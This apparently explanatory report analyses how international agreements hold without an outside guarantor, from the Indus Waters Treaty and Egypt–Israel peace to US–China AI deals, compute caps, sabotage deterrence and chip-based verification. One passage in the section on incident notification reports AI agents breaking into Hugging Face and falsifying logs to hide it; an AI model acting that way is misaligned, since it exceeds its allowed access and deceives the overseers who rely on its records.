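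In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. The next day India announced it would hold the Indus Waters Treaty, which the World Bank had brokered, in abeyance until Pakistan credibly gave up its support for cross-border terrorism. The treaty has no clause that lets one side suspend it, and it remains in force until both governments ratify a replacement. Pakistan warned that it would treat any attempt to stop or divert its water as an act of war. The World Bank's president, Ajay Banga, said the Bank had no role beyond facilitator.

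India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, and the ceasefire did not restore the Indus Waters Treaty. In June a court of arbitration ruled that India's announcement that it was holding the treaty in abeyance did not end the court's authority to hear a case Pakistan had already brought. India rejected the ruling, as it had rejected the court from the start. At the end of 2025 the treaty was still in abeyance. India had stopped taking part in the treaty's commission, although it had passed on some flood warnings through diplomats that summer.

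India's complaint was about the attack, not water. Keohane argued that states can strengthen cooperation by linking issues, because a cheater then has more to lose. In this case, linking issues weakened cooperation, because India used a working water agreement to put pressure on Pakistan over the attack. Monitors and water experts could do little to resolve the complaint, since they had no authority to decide whether Pakistan was responsible. An outside guarantor of the treaty would have faced the same question before it could decide whether to punish India.

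The treaty's long survival may also owe less to its design than it seems. India has had little capacity to store water on the western rivers, so it could not have withheld much during the earlier wars. Building large dams takes years, which gives Pakistan time to respond, but it also creates the kind of power shift Powell describes. Once India could hold back a season's water, Pakistan would have to rely much more on India's restraint. The treaty's 65-year record under one balance of power is therefore limited evidence of what would happen under another.

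### Egypt and Israel

The peace between Egypt and Israel has lasted since 1979, but the United States did much more than mediate. President Carter brokered the Camp David Accords in September 1978 and the peace treaty the following March. The United States then paid both countries and stayed to monitor the peace.

The Camp David talks may get too much of the credit for peace between Egypt and Israel. Beardsley points out that the two countries had fought five wars and learned what another would be like. The Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, had already visited Jerusalem in 1977, at the risk of alienating Arab allies and his own public. Neither he nor the Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, wanted to offend Washington by letting high-profile talks fail.

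The peace terms between Egypt and Israel left each side able to defend itself. Israel returned the Sinai peninsula in stages, and the last troops left in April 1982. Egypt sent an ambassador in early 1980, about a month after the first large withdrawal. Both countries kept their armies, but Egypt may station only limited forces in most of Sinai and, unless Israel agrees to more, only police near the border. Either army would have to cross some 200 kilometres of desert to attack, and an Egyptian advance would break rules that are easy to check from the air.

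Foreign observers monitor the Sinai Peninsula under the 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel. The treaty bars either country from dismissing the peacekeepers alone, because Egypt told a UN force in Sinai to leave in 1967 and war followed within weeks. Soviet opposition prevented the UN from providing a new force, so the United States organized the Multinational Force and Observers outside the UN. It began work in 1982 and is far too small to stop either army.

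The peace treaty between Egypt and Israel provides for arbitration. Israel kept a small piece of beachfront at Taba after it withdrew from Sinai, and the two governments eventually submitted the border dispute to a tribunal. It ruled for Egypt in 1988, and Israel handed over Taba the next year. The land was tiny, so Israel gave up little by complying compared with the value of the peace.

Whether the United States was a guarantor depends on how one reads a memorandum it gave Israel on the day of the treaty. In it, Washington said it would respond to an Egyptian violation with whatever measures it considered appropriate, possibly including military ones. Egypt rejected the memorandum, complaining that Washington had not consulted it and that the text assumed Egypt would be the one to break the treaty. The memorandum left the decision to Washington, so it did not oblige the United States to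 fight, but it went further than anything Ahtisaari or the World Bank offered. The case is therefore weak evidence that mediators without force are enough.

Chen and Beardsley use Egypt and Israel as their example of a peace that no single step can explain. They list American and UN efforts since 1973, including ceasefire talks, shuttle diplomacy, an early-warning system in Sinai, UN monitors, Camp David and billions of dollars in aid.

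The aid might be keeping in place a deal that would otherwise fail, as in the example with a δ of 0.4, or it might be rewarding two governments for something they would do anyway. Stopping the aid would be the best way to find out, but no American government has fully tried that. The closest test came in October 2013, when the United States withheld some military aid from Egypt after the army overthrew the elected president. Egypt kept the treaty and worked more closely with Israel against militants in Sinai. But the cut was partial, the United States reversed it in 2015, and Egypt had its own reasons to fight the militants.

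## Whether an AI agreement between states would leave them exposed

An agreement between the United States and China to limit artificial intelligence could resemble the peace between Egypt and Israel, which both kept their armies, or the one in Aceh, where the rebels disbanded theirs. The United States and China would still have their armies and nuclear weapons after signing, so each would keep a fallback defence, as states do in a ceasefire. But if one of them secretly built AI that could overpower those forces, the other would be as exposed as a rebel group that had disarmed.

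The better comparison depends on what the agreement limits. Neither side loses anything by promising to report accidents, but a state that promises to stop developing AI could lose the means to catch up with one that cheats.

### Three possible deals

Under an incident-notification deal, each government would warn the other when an AI system caused or threatened serious harm across the border. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent (a program that acts on its own) accessing websites or other internet resources without permission. A government that kept quiet might avoid embarrassment or hide a weakness. It might also stay silent because it didn't know about the incident. When nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, they tried to conceal the break-in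 by falsifying logs. Whatever the reason for the silence, the other government would still have all its chips, engineers and weapons.

A cap on training compute would limit how much computation anyone may use to train a single model. More computation generally produces a more capable model, so a cheater could get ahead. Satellites can detect a large new data centre but not what its computers are calculating, so a cheater could hide a forbidden training run in a known data centre. The other side's chips and researchers would still be at work, so it could respond with a larger run of its own, probably within months.

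A halt would stop both countries from developing more capable models. Cheating would be most tempting here, because the cheater would advance while its rival stood still. It would also be hard to detect, since much AI research consists of writing code and running small experiments. How exposed the honest side would be depends on what it had given up. It could restart quickly if its data centres had kept running existing models and its researchers had stayed in their jobs. If it had dismantled the data centres and let the research teams scatter, rebuilding could take years, and it would be in much the same position as Walter's disarmed rebels.

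| | Incident notification | Cap on training compute | Halt to development |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a cheater gains | Less embarrassment, a hidden weakness | A more capable model than its rival's | A growing lead over a rival that has stopped |
| How long detection might take | Days if the harm is visible abroad, otherwise perhaps forever | Months for a new site, longer for misuse of a known one | Months to years |
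| What the other side can do | Stop sharing its own reports | Train a larger model too | Restart, quickly if it kept its chips and staff |

To compare these deals, one can combine the earlier conditions on the detection lag (k, here in years) and the chance of permanent victory (w). A deal is then self-enforcing if

δ^k(1 − w) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The numbers in the next table are illustrations, not estimates, with δ set at 0.9 a year. The payoffs come from earlier examples: the shallow treaty for notification, the standard prisoner's dilemma for the cap, and the deep treaty for the halt.

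| Deal | Detection lag | Chance of permanent victory (w) | Left side | Needed | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | 5 years | 0% | 0.59 | 0.17 | Yes |
| Compute cap, lead rarely decisive | 1 year | 10% | 0.81 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Compute cap, lead often decisive | 1 year | 50% | 0.45 | 0.50 | No |
| Halt, slow detection | 2 years | 30% | 0.57 | 0.67 | No |
| Halt, fast detection | 3 months | 30% | 0.68 | 0.67 | Barely |

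A commitment to notify can hold even when violations take a long time to detect, because a state gains so little by staying silent. Whether the cap holds depends on how often a lead would be decisive. If that were more than half the time, the cap would fail even with instant detection. In practice, though, a state caught cheating early has had less time to build a lead, so faster detection lowers w as well as k.

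### How decisive a lead would be

Nobody knows what value of w is realistic. The research organization Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The gap in chips may be much wider. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". China might therefore keep up with American models for now but struggle to respond if the United States broke a compute cap.

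A seven-month lead in AI has not let the United States dictate terms to China, but a broken agreement to halt AI development could produce a longer lead. If both countries stopped with the United States seven months ahead, and China cheated for a year at the normal pace of progress before the United States noticed, China would end up five months ahead, roughly reversing today's positions. If the United States cheated for the same period, it would be 19 months ahead, more than any gap Epoch found.

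These leads would be much larger if AI sped up the cheater's own research. If that research ran at three times the normal pace, a year of cheating would put China ahead by 29 months of ordinary progress, or the United States ahead by 43 months if it were the cheater. The cheater's lead might also keep growing after the other side restarted its research.

There is evidence that AI already helps with AI research, but it is hard to say how much. In a survey from August 2025, Anthropic's engineers and researchers said that its model Claude had made them about 50 per cent more productive. But people are poor judges of this. In a trial by the research group METR earlier that year, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them 20 per cent faster when they had taken 19 per cent longer. Those tools are long out of date, so the trial is stronger evidence that self-reports are unreliable than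 that today's systems don't help.

Speeding up one part of research also speeds up the whole by less than it might seem. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system had made an important calculation in training its Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. Similarly, if programming is half of a project and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project goes only 1.8 times faster. This limit disappears if AI can do everything, including choosing experiments and interpreting the results, though the experiments would still need chips.

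Those who expect a lead in AI to become decisive are thinking mainly of the full automation of AI research. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated that this would probably compress more than three years of progress into less than one. They put the chance of it compressing more than ten years of progress at about 20 per cent. A country that automated its AI research a few months before its rival could be years ahead by the time the rival did the same.

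Sceptics reply that a better AI model does not immediately make a country stronger. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that powerful technologies spread slowly because organizations have to change how they work to use them. An army would have to test new weapons, build them in large numbers and train people to rely on them, which would give its rival time to respond. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it did not gain lasting control over the Soviet Union. But it had few bombs for most of that period, and a very capable AI might help design and build the weapons its owner lacked.

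The evidence so far favours the sceptics about leads of the present size. It is much less informative about a lead in fully automated research, because no country has had one. How close states are to full automation when they sign a limit therefore matters a great deal. If a cap keeps both states well short of it, a cheater still has much work to do, which gives the honest side time to react, as in a ceasefire. A halt agreed when both are close to full automation would be more dangerous, because a short period of secret work might give the cheater a large and growing lead.

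### Enforcement by sabotage

A state that couldn't catch up with a cheater might still be able to stop it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), an AI-safety researcher and two technology executives, describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance before it succeeds. Their concern is superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks.

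A state that builds superintelligence can threaten its rivals if it keeps control of it, and endangers everyone if it loses control. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* explains that rivals therefore have reason to intervene in either case. They might corrupt a training run by hacking or, at the extreme, bomb a data centre. A state that expects this has little to gain from trying to build superintelligence. This form of deterrence is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name that echoes mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers refrain from striking first because they fear retaliation. MAIM works by preventing a rival's victory instead of punishing it afterwards, so it does not depend on the victim surviving an attack.

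In the compute-cap example, with a detection lag of one year, the deal holds as long as w, the chance that cheating brings permanent victory, is below about 44 per cent. Suppose w would be 60 per cent if nobody interfered. If the rival could sabotage half of all attempts, w would fall to 30 per cent and the cap would hold without an outside guarantor. But if better security let the rival stop only one attempt in five, w would be 48 per cent and the cap would fail.

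*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would rest entirely on the threat of missile attacks, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that security would have to be strong enough to keep AI out of the hands of terrorists and other non-state groups, but weak enough for rival states to see each other's progress and interfere with it. It is hard to see how anyone could aim for that level of security, since a company that locks out criminals will usually make spying harder for foreign states too.

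States would also need to know what would provoke an attack. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found that the researchers interviewed disagreed about whether red lines for automated research are a good idea. One said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger that prompted it. For example, a limit on computing power is fairly concrete, but a cleverly designed project might become dangerous while staying under it. A ban on AI that improves itself is closer to the real concern, but self-improvement is so hard to define that the ban might cover ordinary programming tools.

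Other critics, including Wildeford in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that the nuclear comparison works at all. The essay *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* also questions the comparison, and argues that MAIM does not settle into a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own. That claim is too strong, because whether mutual restraint is an equilibrium depends on how well each side can see and sabotage the other's work, as the compute-cap example illustrates. The essay is more convincing on the risk of miscalculation. A government that can't see how far its rival has got may attack a harmless project, or wait too long to stop a dangerous one.

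The proposal's defenders say the threat of sabotage will exist whether or not anyone likes it. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe MAIM as a dynamic that states already face and say they are not advocating attacks. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They think the right stabilizing measures could make the resulting threats less dangerous. For example, the original paper suggests making clear in advance how each side would escalate and putting large data centres far from cities.

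This is a reasonable answer to those who call MAIM reckless, because the alternative may be the same threats without any rules. It is a weaker answer to those who doubt that sabotage would work, since a government can't sabotage a project it hasn't found, and might be unwilling to sabotage one it has. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that sabotage has usually happened in wartime and that destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation between Washington and Beijing. Sabotage has happened in peacetime too. For example, the computer worm Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

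Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would probably work better alongside an agreement than instead of one. A treaty could define the forbidden activity and give each side a way to show it was complying, while the threat of sabotage would discourage cheating. Without agreed terms, a state could sabotage a rival's legitimate project, claim it was acting to prevent a threat, and use the delay to get ahead.

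### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Nothing the United States and China have announced so far limits the AI that either may build. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using President Trump's preferred term for AI. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that Trump said just before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is".

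The United States and China have different hopes for their AI dialogue. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance". Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called it an "important pathway" for global AI and said the United Nations should have the central role in governing the technology. The disagreement does not matter much yet, because a promise to exchange views needs no enforcement. If one side stops talking, the other can stop too and will have lost almost nothing.

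The incident channel needs little enforcement either. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The government responsible would want the other side to know it was an accident before the other side retaliated. Convincing them would be harder. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, but a government that had ordered an attack could use the channel to call it an accident. Technical evidence would help more than a threat of punishment.

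The channel also needs practical arrangements that the two governments have yet to describe. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to tell the other. Triolo told VOA that each country would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents, and then a shared threshold for passing those reports on.

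On 10 November Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He has named uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups as possible later topics. Agreements on these could be fairly easy to keep, because neither government gains if a terrorist group obtains a weapon from the other's AI. A government might still neglect controls that slow its own companies.

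Trump and Xi went further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, at least by the American account. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi saying that AI must always remain under human control, but does not mention military decisions.

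Presidents Xi and Biden set a narrower precedent in November 2024, when they agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The article adds that the Trump administration has not explained how much human involvement would be enough. A commander might have to approve every strike, or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar notes that neither government has said how anyone would monitor compliance.

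A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons may not need monitoring, because each leader has strong reasons not to let a machine start a nuclear war. In ordinary combat, though, a side might gain speed by taking humans out of decisions. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies, and warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A rival would find it hard to prove that humans were no longer deciding, since an officer who studies a recommendation looks much the same from outside as one who approves it without reading.

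If one state cheated, the honest side would not be very exposed in peacetime. It would still have all its weapons, and if it had already built and tested automated systems, it could give them more autonomy once it suspected cheating. The greatest danger would be in the first hours of a war, when it might not have time to adjust. No outsider could punish the cheater quickly enough to help then, so clearer terms and better evidence of compliance would be more useful than a guarantee.

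Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when they would be negotiated or how they would apply. If each country only has to test its own models more carefully, the guardrails may need no enforcement beyond each government's interest in avoiding accidents. If they limit computing power or capabilities, each government will have to decide how large a lead by the other it could survive. Trump expects to see Xi again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

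## What could stand in for a guarantor of AI agreements between states

No outside power could force both the United States and China to keep an agreement on AI. Britain was a credible guarantor in Zimbabwe partly because it was much stronger than the armies it might have had to fight. No country has that advantage over the United States or China, and each can veto action by the UN Security Council. Russia could threaten either one with nuclear weapons, but nobody would believe it would use them over a secret data centre.

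A guarantor with soldiers in the right place can detect a violation, deter it by threatening punishment, or prevent it from succeeding. The United States and China would have to find other ways to do these things.

| Possible substitute | Detects violations? | Deters them? | Prevents them? | Whom the parties must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification by the parties | Yes | Only if the victim can respond | No | Their own spies, and whoever builds the equipment |
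| Controls built into chips | Yes | Only if the victim can respond | Yes, if the chips enforce rules | Chip makers, and whoever can change the rules |
| An international inspectorate | Yes, mainly at declared sites | By exposing the cheater | No | The inspectors and the states that direct them |
| States that supply chips | Partly, through sales records | By threatening to stop sales | Slows a cheater down | A few governments, most of them close to Washington |
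| Neutral states and scientists | Sometimes | No | No | The neutrals' honesty and competence |

### What inspectors and sensors could find

To check whether states are following a rule on AI, inspectors have to find out whether each known data centre is doing only what its operator declares, and whether there are any data centres they don't know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways of finding out, which it calls layers. The methods are meant for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months.

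| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a record of its work for confidential analysis | States may not trust the manufacturer |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Readings show how much computing took place, and inspectors repeat some of the declared work to see if it matches | Inspectors need separate computers that both sides trust |
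| Whistleblowers | Staff can report violations safely | Those involved may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Good liars may escape detection |
| National intelligence | Each state spies on the other | Third parties can't easily check the findings |

The last three layers need little new technology, so states could use them soonest. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the first three until researchers make substantial progress. They write that each layer, if fully implemented, could verify compliance by itself. That claim is ambitious, since most of the equipment doesn't exist yet.

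Weak layers can be useful in combination. In the earlier repeated game, the deal held if a cheater had about an 11 per cent chance of being exposed each year, which three independent layers with a 4 per cent chance each would provide. Whistleblowing and interviews are not fully independent, though, because a government can defeat both by frightening its staff into silence. The 11 per cent figure also assumes that cheating cannot bring permanent victory.

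In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) find that the vast majority of the methods they studied need years of research, but that physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could already visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Later, the time a chip takes to respond to signals from servers around the world might confirm its location.

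Inspectors need to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are. One way to find out is compute accounting, in which they add up the computing time spent on permitted work and see how much is left over. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors confirm that 7 million went on permitted work, 200,000 remain unexplained. Suppose also that the agreement forbids training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps in AI training. On Nvidia's H100 chip, running at half its top speed, a run of that size takes about 560,000 chip-hours, so the data centre could not have completed one in that month's unexplained time. But three data centres with the same gap could have done it together, and one could do it alone in three months.

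To narrow the gap, inspectors would repeat samples of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trusted, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". They see more promise in limiting the connections between chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast links to each other but a very slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry a chatbot's answers but not enough data for the group to take part efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code.

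### How small a hidden project could be

A state that keeps its declared data centres clean could still cheat in an undeclared one. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can find most sites with at least 10,000 H100s or their equivalent, if nobody is trying to hide them. A site of that size uses about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. The estimate comes from one open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. A state that was trying to hide a site might also conceal one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

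Whether a hidden site matters depends on the training limit. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would ban training runs above thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The table shows roughly how long a hidden site would need to reach each threshold, assuming again that H100s run at half speed and work together without difficulty.

| Size of hidden site | How it looks from outside | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
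|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | Unusually large cooling plant for its size | 2 days | 6 years |
| 1,000 chips | Cooling like that of a hospital or supermarket | 3 weeks | 64 years |
| 100 chips | Fits in a 12-metre container | 8 months | 640 years |

The lower limit is nearly impossible to police by looking for buildings. But a cheater that breaks it slightly gains little, since by 2025 some companies had openly released models trained with more computation than it allows. The higher limit is much easier to police, but it leaves very capable AI legal.

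Better algorithms make both limits harder to keep. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today would take 10^24 in a little over six years, and a hidden site of 1,000 chips could train it in three weeks. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), therefore want to restrict research on algorithms too. That would slow the fall in required computation, but research is harder to monitor than chips.

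Investigators could follow chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Tracking every new chip would keep that number from growing, but the missing chips would remain a worry until they wore out.

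Koopmanschap and Barten do not specify what should happen after someone finds a violation. From verification alone, the victim learns only that it is time to respond. Verification can replace a guarantor if the victim still has a good response available.

### Chips that check the rules or enforce them

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building inspection into the hardware. The manufacturer would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, the guarantee processor, which would handle everything entering or leaving the chip. The guarantee processor would sign statements about the chip's work with a secret key. Thousands of these processors could combine their records into one statement, for example that a model took less than a certain amount of computation to train, without revealing the exact amount or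 how the model works. If anyone broke open the case, the device would erase the key, and it could also destroy the chip by blowing tiny fuses.

The device's main attraction is secrecy. An American company could prove to China that it had kept within a limit without showing Chinese inspectors its models. Petrie and colleagues compare the device to a trusted third party, which rival powers find it very hard to agree on. But states would have to trust the device instead, and a government that suspects its rival of spying will also suspect that rival of building a secret way into the device.

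*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests several ways states could come to trust chips that enforce an agreement between them. Each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor for every chip, and the chip would lock unless both processors gave the same output. Inspectors could also examine one finished device in every thousand. If a state had tampered with 1,000 devices, the inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of examining at least one of them, and with 5,000 the chance would be over 99 per cent. Sampling would therefore protect well against secret training on a large scale. But a state might need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model, and the inspectors would have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of examining that device.

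Petrie and colleagues think very strong physical security and sophisticated verification could take several years to achieve. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about one version, which they say engineers could probably design and test in under two years and then add to existing chips. Even a perfect device could not detect, for example, whether someone using a model to look for weaknesses in a computer system meant to repair them or exploit them.

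In a verification-only design, the device reports what the chip has done, and the other states decide how to respond. In a rule-enforcing design, it blocks forbidden work on the chip, such as training a model above a set size. The second design comes closer to a guarantor than any other option because it prevents violations directly, whereas a guarantor state would have to decide whether keeping its promise was worth a war.

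Aarne and Petrie think an agreement that only verifies compliance would probably be more stable than one in which the chips themselves enforce the rules. If one side breaks a verification-only agreement, the other can drop the limits at once and start catching up. Under a rule-enforcing agreement, a state that had secretly learned to unlock its own chips could race ahead while its rival's chips still obeyed the rules, and the rival could not defend itself by dropping the limits too.

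The earlier condition for a compute cap shows how much a delay in responding to cheating could matter. Suppose cheating has a 40 per cent chance of bringing permanent victory, and the victim detects it after a year. If the victim can respond immediately, the left side of the condition is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, above the 0.50 needed for the cap to hold. If the victim needs two more years to unlock or replace its chips, the left side falls to 0.44 and the cap fails.

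Rule-enforcing chips would be better if a violation lasting a few hours could do irreparable harm, because no victim could respond in time. Aarne and Petrie do not find such rapid harm plausible at present. They also point out that enforcement makes it harder for a state to leave an agreement suddenly. The state could still make chips without the enforcement device, but other states would have time to react.

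Their case that such agreements can last rests on a simple model in which two states either keep the agreement or race for dominance. Suppose that keeping it is worth 1 to a state, winning the race is worth 1.5, and losing or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If the first to cheat has a 75 per cent chance of winning, and the race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, cheating is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, so the state is almost indifferent. If faster detection cut its chance of winning to 60 per cent, cheating would be worth only 0.81. But a state that valued winning at 2 and had the original 75 per cent chance would cheat unless it thought catastrophe was at least 33 per cent likely. The agreement therefore depends heavily on how dangerous leaders think AI is, which no device can verify.

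### Who could change the rules

AI changes too quickly for anyone to write permanent rules into a chip, so a chip that enforces rules needs a way to update them. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a few major states or blocs, called approvers, should each have to sign any change. Each set of rules would expire after perhaps three months, and a chip without a valid set would lock. A new restriction would need the consent of every approver, including the one least worried about the risk.

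If the approvers failed to agree on new rules, every chip could lock when the old rules expired. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the existing rules. This works poorly if the only approvers are the United States and China, because a majority would require both. Either could then threaten to shut down the other's chips by refusing to sign, which would be especially dangerous if it had already unlocked its own.

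If one signature were enough to approve the rules, a state could agree to stricter ones and then secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. Chips could report which rules they were running, but a state might claim that some chips had been lost in transit. A third approver would help, although two of the three could then act together against the other.

Voting among many states would avoid a deadlock, but a majority could write rules that slowed one country's chips. Washington and Beijing would probably both insist on a veto. The designers also suggest always letting chips do small or previously approved jobs, so that an expired rule would stop new research without shutting down hospitals. This would make a deadlock much less frightening, but they think the feature would be hard to build into early versions.

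### What inspectors could not secure in Iran

Many proposals for governing AI take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model. The agency, founded in 1957, checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. It uses visiting inspectors, over 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 23,000 seals. If it finds a breach, its board of member states can report the country to the Security Council, but the agency cannot impose sanctions or use force.

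*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) identifies three gaps in this system. States with a veto can protect themselves and their allies from punishment. Detecting secret nuclear work in Iraq and Iran depended partly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. And states can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as North Korea did in 2003. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that enforcing international agreements remains hard when geopolitical tension is high. An AI agency would deal mainly with two states that have vetoes and are each other's chief rival.

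The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran shows what inspection can and cannot do. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. In return, the United States, the European Union and the UN lifted sanctions. The limits were meant to keep Iran about a year away from having enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb, instead of two or three months, so that inspectors would have time to notice a violation and other governments time to act.

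In January 2016 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the steps required by the 2015 nuclear deal, and over the next two years it repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. President Trump left the deal anyway in May 2018 and brought back American sanctions. Better inspections could not have answered his objections, which were that important limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad.

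Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, then exceeded both in July 2019. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, and had reduced inspectors' access. Iran's fallback defence was its ability to resume enrichment, but that threat had not kept Washington in the deal. The IAEA could verify Iran's actions, but it had no power to secure the sanctions relief Iran had been promised.

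The deal did contain an unusually strong penalty, known as snapback. Any participant could report a serious breach to the Security Council, and UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that vote and so force the sanctions back, whereas vetoes normally block sanctions. Britain, France and Germany triggered the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, although Russia and China disputed their validity. By then Iran had been exceeding the deal's limits for six years, and Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites.

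The snapback provision in the Iran nuclear deal shows that negotiators can write a penalty that no veto can block. But it could be used only against Iran, and the United States faced no comparable penalty for leaving the deal. An agreement between the United States and China would need penalties for both, and the most obvious is to let each side resume whatever it had stopped if the other breaks the agreement.

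The terms for leaving an agreement matter as well as the inspections. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends that states give four months' notice before withdrawing, which is about how long the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre has taken so far. Only 28 per cent of the 86 agreements in an earlier study had notice periods that short. Finke wants signatories to be free to react if an outsider starts catching up, but a longer period would give them more protection from each other.

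Finke also argues that if states cannot switch off each other's chips, their main reason to comply will be to protect their reputations. That seems too pessimistic for an agreement that leaves both sides able to restart quickly, but more plausible for a long halt.

### States that control the supply of chips

Advanced AI chips depend on a few companies, which gives those companies' governments some of the power of a guarantor. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and that the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Two South Korean firms and one American firm produce the special memory that AI chips use. If these governments agreed to cut off supplies to any country that broke an AI agreement, they could punish it without military force.

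A chip embargo would be a slow punishment, because a cheater would keep the chips it already had. If a quarter of its remaining chips wore out each year, it would still have more than half of its original stock after two years. An embargo would therefore work better against a project that needs several years of new chips than against one that is nearly finished. It would also harm the suppliers, who would lose customers.

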